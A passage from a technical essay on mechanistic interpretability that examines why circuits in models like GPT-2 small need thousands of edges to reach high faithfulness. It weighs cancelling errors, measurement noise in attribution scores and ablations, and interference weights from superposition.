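If the circuit restores only the supporting edges instead, the logit difference is S + O and F = S / (S − O). When the opposing edges are half as strong as the supporting ones, F can range from −1 to 2, depending on which edges the circuit contains.

With Elimadi's name-swapped baseline, the F of −0.97 for a single edge means that the circuit favours the wrong name almost three times as strongly as the full model favours the right one. The curve is lowest at 32 edges, where F is −1.08. In an additive model, the opposing effects would have to total at least 1.08 times the full recovery, and the supporting effects at least 2.08 times. An error of 0.05 in F would be less than 2% of their combined magnitude, which is at least 3.16. The end of the curve therefore takes many edges partly because the model's behaviour is the difference between two larger, opposing sums. This estimate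 is rough, because an edge may act differently in a mostly corrupted model than in a clean one.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models (2024)* looked for circuits of SAE features that handle garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest the wrong grammatical structure. In Pythia-70M, the circuit for one type of sentence had a faithfulness (F) of 3.48, and the circuit for another had 0.20. The first circuit produced a much stronger preference for its answer than the full model did, so the features outside it must have been reducing that preference. An F above 1 is therefore no better than one below 1 if the aim is to explain what the whole model does.

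### Reaching 95% through errors that cancel

A circuit with an F of 0.95 may be missing more than 5% of the mechanism. It would get the same score by omitting supporting edges worth 0.05 in total or by omitting supporting edges worth 0.30 and opposing edges worth 0.25. If effects are additive, the completeness test can't distinguish these cases, because the omitted edges have a faithfulness of 0.05 in both.

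Errors can also cancel between prompts. A circuit with an F of 1.4 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half averages 0.95, though it isn't close to the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts in the share of the logit difference that the original IOI circuit recovered. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and that the average for such a circuit may partly reflect very high scores offsetting very low ones.

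Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider this variation largely benign. They measure a circuit's error on each prompt as |1 − F| and find that the worst values tend to occur where the model's own behaviour is weak, which makes the denominator of F small. A shortfall of 0.5 logits gives an F of 0.9 on a prompt where full recovery is 5 logits, but −9 on a prompt where it is 0.05 logits.

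This probably explains the enormous outliers. It less clearly explains the spread across the middle half of the prompts, which does not depend on a few extreme ratios. Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit scored substantially higher when they averaged the percentages for single prompts than when they averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Weak prompts have more influence on the first kind of average. When researchers compare circuits at 90% and 95%, the choice of average could affect the score more than thousands of extra edges.

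### Rewarding performance or closeness

Mueller and colleagues argue that the word "faithfulness" covers two legitimate goals. One is to find components that help the model do a task, and the other is to find everything that has a strong effect, helpful or not. This is why their benchmark measures two areas. With k now standing for the share of edges kept, from 0 to 1, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

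CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

A higher CPR is better and has no upper limit. The best CMD is 0, which requires the circuit to match the full model at every size. Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. They rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

The two measures can give very different results. On IOI, EAP-IG circuits in Gemma-2 2B have a CPR of 3.20, so averaged over all sizes, they favour the right name about three times as strongly as the full model, relative to the baseline. Their CMD is 0.04, close to the ideal. In GPT-2 small, exact edge patching achieves a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02. A method that learns which edges to keep to preserve the model's output has a CPR of only 0.97, but its CMD of 0.03 is almost as good.

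*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split in a competition based on the benchmark. One team removed edges whose scores had an unstable sign across samples, then filled a fixed proportion of each circuit with the strongest supporting edges and the rest by absolute score. This gave especially good CMD scores. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and achieved the best CPR results. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method appears to depend on the measure.

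Neither CMD nor CPR directly measures how many edges the last few percent of faithfulness requires. Both use a linear axis, on which circuits with up to 5% of the edges occupy only 5% of the width. Calculated over all 16 of Elimadi's sizes, the IOI curve has a CMD of about 0.06 and a CPR of about 0.94. These scores look nearly perfect, even though the curve starts far below zero and passes 0.95 only with thousands of edges. The linear axis mostly measures the tail, and about 70% of the CMD comes from circuits with more than 1,000 edges, where F is already at least 0.87. On Elimadi's logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width, the same curve has an area of 0.87 out of a possible 10.4. This area mostly reflects how soon a small circuit starts to work.

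With CMD, a circuit that is too strong at one size does not offset one that is too weak at another, but errors that cancel within a single circuit go undetected.

### What the curve leaves open

A long tail is unsurprising in a network of this kind. An edge's effect depends on the product of several factors, including how much the sending component's output changes, how strongly the receiving component responds and how much of that response reaches the output. Products of many independent factors tend towards a lognormal distribution, whether or not the edges do anything useful. Training might also produce a tail by giving the model a few general mechanisms and many specialised ones. The crossing points in the first table are not enough to distinguish these origins, and observing a departure from the additive model is not enough to establish what caused it.

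Averaging over prompts also hides how the tail edges contribute to F. Suppose that 10,000 tail edges together add 0.10 to F. Each might add 0.00001 on every prompt, or 0.001 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest. The effects could also be random leakage, positive about as often as negative, that happens to sum to 0.10 on the prompts tested. The faithfulness curve could be identical in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires other measurements, such as the effects on single prompts, the effect of removing many weak edges at once, or the faithfulness curve for a model trained differently.

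## The view that the tail comes from the measurement

Researchers could find a long tail even in a network where only a few components mattered. Scores from a limited set of prompts contain random error, gradient estimates are inaccurate for some components, and the choice of ablation changes how much of the behaviour a circuit seems to fail to reproduce. Most of the studies behind this view test whether circuits are stable and accurate. The researchers don't claim that the whole tail is an artefact, but together their results give good reason to think that part of it is.

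### A tail made of random error

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had any average effect on the logit difference. On a single prompt, an edge's score would still come out slightly positive or negative. Let these scores vary independently with a standard deviation of s = 0.01 logits, and let a researcher average them over n = 200 prompts. Each edge's average then has a standard error of

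s / √n = 0.01 / √200 ≈ 0.0007 logits

Ranking the edges by absolute score gives a list that looks like a real result. The top edge scores about 0.0030 and the median edge about 0.0005. The absolute scores add up to about 18 logits, roughly five times the 3.56 logits by which GPT-2 small favours the right name. The total is this large because taking absolute values counts random error as attribution. If the researcher keeps the signs, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.13 logits.

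The errors follow a normal distribution, so the edges that score above t standard errors hold a share e^(−t²/2) of the mass.

| Share of attribution mass | Threshold t | Edges needed | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.18 | 7,770 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.46 | 21,000 | 65% |
| 95% | 0.32 | 24,300 | 75% |

This tail is much flatter than the one Elimadi measured for SAE features, where 3% of the active features held half of the mass. But real errors vary in size from edge to edge, and are larger for an edge that carries a large change in activation than for one that carries almost none. If the standard errors followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the zero-effect scores would be at least as uneven as the lognormal effects in the previous section, where 2.3% of the edges held half the total. So we can't tell error from effect by the shape of the tail alone.

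Adding prompts is a better test because it shrinks the errors but not the real effects. In the example, 800 prompts would cut the total from 18 logits to 9, and 20,000 would cut it to under 2. Researchers can also compare each score with its own standard error, but they have to allow for the number of edges, because about 1,600 of the 32,491 zero-effect edges would pass an ordinary 95% significance test. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of components scanned. For the whole graph, this raises the threshold from 2 standard errors to about 4.8, and the top edge in the example would usually fall below that.

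Some circuit-discovery methods already filter edges in this way, though less strictly. One is the sign filter from the 2025 competition, which *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes in detail. It resamples the dataset τ times, scores every edge on each copy and keeps an edge only if the following interval lies beyond a set cut-off on one side of zero:

μ ± z · σ / √τ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores across the copies. However, σ is already an estimate of the standard error, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow. A researcher could shrink it as far as they liked by resampling the same prompts more often. With ten copies and a cut-off near zero, more than half of the edges with no effect would pass.

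### Variation between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt and found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. With plain EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To test how this affects circuits, they then drew 100 resampled datasets for eight combinations of model and task, ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in either. The index averaged 0.56, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their edges. The averages for individual combinations ranged from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject–verb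 agreement, with 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits found from a single dataset are statistically unreliable.

The variation in exact effects is weaker evidence that noise produces the tail than it first appears. An effect can differ between prompts because the component does more on some of them. The error in the mean also shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so if the standard deviation is half the mean, 200 prompts determine the mean to within about 3.5%. For an edge with no effect, the mean measured over 200 prompts would be close to zero, and the standard deviation would typically be around 20 times the mean. A ratio of 0.5 therefore suggests a real and fairly consistent effect. However, the weakest edges may have much higher ratios, and the exact measurements cover only one model and one task.

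The overlap figure also comes from the top of the ranking instead of the tail. With the default settings, the circuits had between 1 and 26 edges, and the overlap score of 1.00 came from a circuit with a single edge. Some were probably too small to do much. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, five versions of the method produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and each gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts.

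Sampling error does not easily explain a second result. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling an old one, the average overlap rose to 0.79. Resampling is supposed to imitate the variation between new datasets, so the two figures should be similar if the datasets are the same size. Something else may have differed between the tests.

The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally. If two 20-edge circuits share their top 16 edges and differ in the last four, the index is 0.67. But if the effects are proportional to 1/r, where r is an edge's rank, the shared edges account for 94% of each circuit's total effect. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. That would be consistent with a tail of real but similar effects, where small errors determine which edges are included.

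### Errors in gradient estimates

More prompts do not remove an error that goes in the same direction on every prompt, and gradient estimates can make such errors. An attribution score is only the first term of a longer series. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the next one. With δ for the change in a component's activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the output Y,

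effect = ∇Y · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The second term corrects for how the gradient changes as the activation moves towards its corrupted value. Calculating it takes one extra backward pass.

In GPT-2 small, this correction mattered most clearly for head 4.11, which belongs to the original IOI circuit. Its effect by exact patching was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Its plain attribution score was only 0.174, ranking it 27th, so a researcher who relied on that score would have mistaken one of the model's most important heads for a minor one. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

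The errors came mostly from the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. It is therefore hard to tell that a component's score is wrong by inspecting the component alone. They instead propose a reliability score that divides the size of the second term by the size of the first. At a threshold of 0.3 in Pythia-410M, this score flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

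Attribution correctly identified 19 of the 20 strongest heads, missing only head 4.11. Agreement was lower across the full ranking, which consists mostly of weaker heads. Zhang and Wang report a Kendall's τ of 0.57 for GPT-2 small on IOI, which means that attribution put about 22% of all pairs of heads in the wrong order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was about 30%. The second-order correction left the GPT-2 correlation almost unchanged, so it fixed a few large errors without improving the order of the weak heads.

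Accuracy also depends on the task. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five strongest heads as a percentage of the range of true effects. For plain attribution in Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% on IOI and 53% on factual questions. A version of the correction that moves from the clean activation to the corrupted one in five steps reduced these errors to 4% and 49%. Errors as large as those on factual questions could misplace many components, even among the strongest.

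For SAE features, however, the approximation was very good. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects for about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small and found correlations above 0.999. The largest effects dominate this correlation, so the estimates for very weak features could still have large relative errors. But approximation error is unlikely to be the main reason feature scores have a long tail.

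An earlier check found a much weaker fit. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared exact and estimated edge effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and found an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.53. That R² corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, which is so close to the slope that the exact and estimated scores must have had nearly the same spread. The shallow slope therefore mostly reflects scatter, though Syed and colleagues took it as a sign that attribution overestimates effects by about a factor of two. They did show that attribution overestimated several of the most extreme edges.

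The choice of output measure can also push components into the tail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that attribution scores are unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean activation is near zero. KL divergence, a common measure, is at its minimum on the clean run because it measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unaltered model. Syed and colleagues note that all gradients are zero at that point, so plain attribution would give every edge a score of zero. Integrated gradients avoid this problem, but KL divergence still doesn't show whether a change helps or hurts performance on the task. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), using it can lead EAP-IG to leave out components that contribute negatively but importantly to the task.

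EAP-IG can also make the opposite error and give a nonzero score to an edge that has no effect, because it multiplies the average gradient along the path by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation a moves from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1, and the output does not depend on a below 1 but would rise if a went higher. The gradient is 0 in the first half and, say, 2 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 · (0 + 2)/2 = 1, although moving a from 0 to 1 does not change the output.

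Wu and colleagues correct this by multiplying each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

score = Σₖ (∂Y/∂a at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

This quantity is called conductance, and their method is called CEAP. In the example, conductance is 0 · 1 + 2 · 0 = 0. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the order of their exact patching effects, while the EAP-IG score does not.

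To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP circuits from different sets overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found therefore comes from the scoring formula. But the CEAP circuits were only about as faithful to the model's behaviour as the EAP-IG circuits.

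### How a scrambled ranking stretches the curve

An edge with no effect adds nothing to F, however high its score. But errors in the scores can still lengthen the curve by ranking useful edges in the wrong order.

Suppose that the first 1,000 edges reach an F of 0.87 and that the missing 0.13 comes from just 300 others. A perfect ranking would need at most 1,300 edges to recover everything. If the 300 are instead scattered at random among the remaining 31,491 edges and their effects add up, the expected curve is

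F(k) = 0.87 + 0.13 · (k − 1,000) / 31,491

It reaches 0.95 only at about 20,400 edges. This is the strongest argument for the measurement view, because it shows how a few hundred useful edges could look like a tail of many thousands. It also gives a baseline for the curve Elimadi measured on IOI.

| Edges kept | F if the order is random after the first 1,000 | Measured F |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
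| 4,000 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, the EAP-IG ranking did little better than chance. By 16,000 edges it was clearly better than chance, so the scores contain some information about which weak edges matter. Cancellation between supporting and opposing edges could also explain the flat part of the curve, which comes from a single run.

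Even exact patching could not reliably rank the edges in the tail. If effects are proportional to 1/r, the edges ranked 5,000th and 5,001st differ by only 0.02%. If each effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, it would take over 12 million prompts to make that difference as large as its standard error. A few hundred prompts would be enough to show that both effects are small. Misplacing an edge by one rank hardly changes the curve, but confusing weak edges with useless ones does.

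If the tail comes from the measurement, a better ranking should shorten it, but the evidence is mixed. Hanna and colleagues found better IOI circuits with exact patching effects than with gradient scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking itself. At each step, the method picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-ranked components and adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the right answer. Its average score on the official leaderboard of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry.

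That lead does not show that the method reaches 95% with fewer components. The leaderboard uses the area under the faithfulness curve (CPR), which is higher when circuits exceed the full model. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise this measure because even a random ranking scores about 0.25 from the largest circuits alone. They therefore added a measure of how often a circuit favours the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

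### How the ablation changes the shortfall

A circuit's score may fall short because of the test rather than missing components. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that the original IOI circuit's score of 87% depended on the number of prompts averaged for mean ablation. They reproduced the 87% with only about four prompts, and the score rose as they added more. They suggested that an average over a few prompts still favours particular wrong names, whereas an average over more prompts removes the information. Part of the missing 13% may therefore have been noise in the replacement values.

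Other choices had large effects too. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads, the average rose to nearly 150%. The score was consistently higher for prompts that start with the repeated name than for prompts that start with the other name. No single number of missing heads is consistent with all of these results.

Miller and colleagues found a clearer case in two tiny transformers whose weights had been compiled from known programs. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits with zero ablation, but their search methods used resample ablation. Zero ablation also removes information that is the same on every input, so restoring the behaviour takes more edges. The search methods therefore appeared to miss edges that were not needed under resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuits and to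 search for them, all three methods recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

Later studies confirm that these choices matter. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found that the circuit disagreed with the model on 19% of prompts when they replaced ablated activations with overall averages, and on 41% when they used a separate average for each position in the prompt. Asiaee found a similar dependence in a small image classifier after removing half of the 512 units in one layer. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when 10% of its remaining units took their values from another image, but only 69% when half of them did.

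Asiaee's results for IOI in GPT-2 small differ even more from the edge-based curve. In this test, the model processes a corrupted prompt while a few heads are given their clean activations. Three heads recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour, and 13 recovered 97.2%. Each estimate used 2,000 trials and had a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Elimadi's edge-based circuits needed more than 8,000 edges to pass 95%.

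The two tests measure different things. A head near the output that receives its clean activation also receives the result of the earlier layers' computation, so the circuit does not need the edges that produced it. In the edge-based test, the circuit has to compute that result itself. Asiaee also caps each trial at 100%, so a patch that overshoots counts as a full recovery. The size of the tail at 95% is therefore meaningful only once the researcher has specified the intervention. The extra edges are still not an error. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and the edges that supply the final heads are part of how the model produces the answer.

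### Small effects under exact patching

Sampling error disappears if both the prompt and the patch are fixed. As Asiaee notes, the network has no randomness, so the same patch on the same prompt always gives the same result, apart from rounding. Exact patching also avoids gradient error. A component's measured effect of 0.001 on the logit difference for a particular prompt is then a fact about the model under that intervention.

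Small effects also appear when they are measured directly. Sheth and colleagues found uneven head effects using direct ablation without gradients. Thousands of the features that Zhang and Wang compared with exact patching also had small effects. Measurement error can explain much of the disorder in the tail and part of the shortfall in a circuit's score, but it can't explain these effects. An exactly measured effect may still be a by-product, because replacing an activation can disturb later computations unrelated to the task.

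The length of the tail also differs between models measured the same way. Elimadi's adversarially trained model needed far fewer edges than the standard one to reach 95% on IOI, with the same graph, prompts and scoring method. If the method alone produced the tail, the two models should need similar numbers of edges. Measurement error could still contribute to the difference, since adversarial training might make the model's response smoother and the gradient scores more accurate. Ranking the edges of both models by exact patching would show how much of the difference remains.

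## The view that the tail is interference inside the network

On this view, the small effects in the tail are real and accurately measured but serve no purpose. The view assumes that a language model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A component that writes one feature would therefore slightly change the readings of many others. Patching would detect these changes as a long tail of small effects, although the model might do just as well or better without them.

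### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120° apart:

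w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

With b = 0, each output is a weighted sum of the three features, followed by ReLU. The weights are the entries of WᵀW.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative values, so the reconstruction is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each of their outputs is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel out and every output is zero.

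This arrangement is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, the expected squared error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for a network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle has a slightly larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.50.

No arrangement avoids the overlap. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the squared overlaps between d unit-length directions in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For three features in two dimensions, the minimum is 1.5, which the triangle achieves with six off-diagonal entries of (−0.5)² = 0.25. For the 12,288 features that Elimadi's autoencoder found in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the formula gives a typical overlap of at least 0.035. One such overlap hardly matters, but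 about 32 features are active at once. If they are equally strong and their overlaps have random signs, the other 31 shift the reading of each feature by about 0.19 of its own strength.

### From overlapping features to interference weights

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat the entries of WᵀW as connections between features. They call these virtual weights, because the network stores only W. In the triangle, the three diagonal weights are useful because they connect each feature to itself, and the six weights of −0.5 are interference weights.

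An interference weight can be large and still have little effect on performance. If each feature is active 1% of the time, zeroing the weight from feature 1 to output 1 raises the expected error by about 0.0099, while zeroing the weight from feature 2 to output 1 lowers it by 0.000026. The second weight is half as large as the first, but its effect on the error is about 390 times smaller. Patching feature 2 would still change output 1 whenever both features are active, and the measurement would be exact.

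Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as "essentially noise", though they present their note as preliminary. They define interference in two ways. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would have in an ideal network with enough room for every feature. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the model's loss (its average prediction error). Suppose a useful weight has an ideal value of 1.0 and an observed value of 0.8. It contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition but is not interference under the second.

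In two toy networks trained from different random starting points, the useful weights were positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy network, the two kinds overlapped in size, so a size threshold could not separate them. Arora and colleagues later applied their learned ranking to a toy network of this type. Removing the lowest-ranked weights brought the loss below the complete network's, as the interference view predicts.

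But some overlap may be useful. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share space only because space is limited, from structural interference, where features share a subspace because the relationships between them matter. A small effect between related features could therefore be part of the computation.

### A transformer rewritten as 331 million weights

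In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for harmful connections in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, with four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They then calculated a virtual weight for each direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, including connections through each attention head. The resulting 331 million virtual weights, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the original model's output exactly.

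The virtual weights depend on one another. For example, the weight from a token to a logit is the dot product of the token's 256-number input vector and the logit's 256-number output vector. Changing either vector to improve one connection also changes thousands of others, so training cannot set each virtual weight to its best value.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

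The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction after "IN" worse. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first time anyone has identified a specific interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Let a be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits and p the model's output probabilities. Then

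effectiveness = ½ · E[Varₚ(a)]

where Varₚ is the variance under p and E is the average over the text. This is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, and its unit is the nat. Removing the weight lowers the logit of j by sw, so

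helpfulness = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + s · w · 1(j is the right token)]

The last factor is 1 when j is right and 0 otherwise. A positive result means that the weight improves the model's predictions.

Suppose w is 2 and s is 1. If the model gives token j a probability of 0.0001, the weight's effectiveness is 0.0002. If the probability is 0.1, the effectiveness is 0.18, 900 times as large. In the second case, the weight is helpful if j is the right token more than about 4.5% of the time, and harmful otherwise. A positive weight towards a token that is never right, such as "utions" after "IN", is always harmful. But the model already gives "utions" such a low probability there that the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

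Whether a weight's helpfulness is positive or negative is hard to measure, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness only for samples of weights, using a billion tokens for their main estimates.

### No gap between working and idle weights

For the direct weights from "IN" to the logits, effectiveness is roughly lognormal and spans ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. The median weight is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. The weights are roughly normally distributed, so the long tail comes mainly from large differences in how plausible the target tokens are.

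Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 nats lower than the 8.32 from guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss (nats) | Share of the improvement retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 99.997% |
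| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 | 99.8% |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 | 98.6% |

An increase of 0.01 nats in loss lowers the probability of the right token by about 1%, so removing 70% of the weights harms performance very little. But when only 1% of the weights were kept, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

The most effective weights are nearly all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family of connections was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful weights are mixed. For example, one feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves those tokens down, but other harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.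 A threshold on effect size can therefore remove idle weights but can't separate useful weights from interference.

Large weights can also cancel out. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position information arriving through attention almost exactly offsets these contributions, so the sum is roughly constant. Removing only one of the two could have a large effect, although together they have almost no influence on where the feature activates.

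### Useful weights also have a long tail

If the tail were pure noise, harmful effects should be about as common and as strong as helpful ones. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, about 40% had negative and about 13% had no effect. These counts alone are weak evidence against noise, since about 43% would still be positive if the signs were random. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful.

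The strengths differ much more. The sample's positive helpfulness values add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and its negative values to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, so total help is about thirteen times total harm. If the effects were additive, scaling up to all 331 million weights would give about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. That much harm would be substantial compared with a loss of 3.38 nats. However, random error inflates both totals, and the effect of removing many weights together may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

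The helpful weights also have a long tail. Keeping 90% of the total positive helpfulness would take 2.43% of all virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. A lognormal distribution with σ ≈ 2.9 among the helpful weights would reproduce both figures, though two points aren't enough to establish the shape.

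This result limits how much interference can explain. Even if someone could delete every harmful weight, the last few percent of the useful contribution would still be spread over tens of millions of weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would make the model sparser.

A defender of the interference view could reply that some helpful weights only compensate for interference. Suppose one unwanted connection raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing either one alone disturbs a good prediction and increases the loss, so both count as helpful, even though removing both would leave the logit unchanged. The 47.6% figure comes from measuring helpfulness one weight at a time, so it may include weights like these, which do no useful work independently.

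### How far a one-layer result extends

The main advantage of such a small model is that its tokens and logits need no interpretation, because they correspond directly to the vocabulary. The weight from "IN" to "utions" therefore can't be the result of a badly chosen feature. In a model with many layers, most connections run between features that researchers must first extract, so a strange connection may just mean that the features are wrong.

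The experiment also used a one-layer model, so it leaves out how interference in larger models can accumulate across layers or be corrected by later ones. The model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so some harmful weights might have shrunk with more training. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights, but had no further evidence.

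These measurements are also not directly comparable with the faithfulness curves for GPT-2 small. Turner and colleagues average over all kinds of text, whereas a circuit experiment tests one behaviour, so a weight that is useful for completing chemical names could be interference on IOI prompts. An edge in GPT-2 small also carries a component's entire output, so it may combine many useful and harmful virtual weights. The result shows that interference can produce many small, real effects, but not what share of the tail edges on IOI are interference.

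### The cost of ignoring noise

Even if the effects a circuit omits were pure noise, guaranteeing the circuit's behaviour would require showing that the noise stays small. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured what this requires. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models use a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

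Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. A proof must remain valid whatever the unexplained parts do, so it is in effect an ablation that sets those parts to their most damaging values. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treats each path through the model individually takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Using more of the explanation reduces this to about 2²¹ operations, but the guarantee falls to 70.2%. It falls to 31.6% when the proof handles errors in the attention calculation using the method that requires the least computation.

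The attention calculation multiplies four matrices. In the model the researchers studied most closely, the strongest pattern in the product has a singular value of about 7,440, while the next has a singular value of less than 15. After the researchers removed the leading patterns from the four matrices, the remaining numbers looked random. Multiplying these remainders gives the actual error, which changes the difference between two attention scores in the same row by at most 1.85 before scaling. It is much harder to guarantee that the error is small without doing the full multiplication.

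| How the error is bounded | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders exactly | 1.85 |
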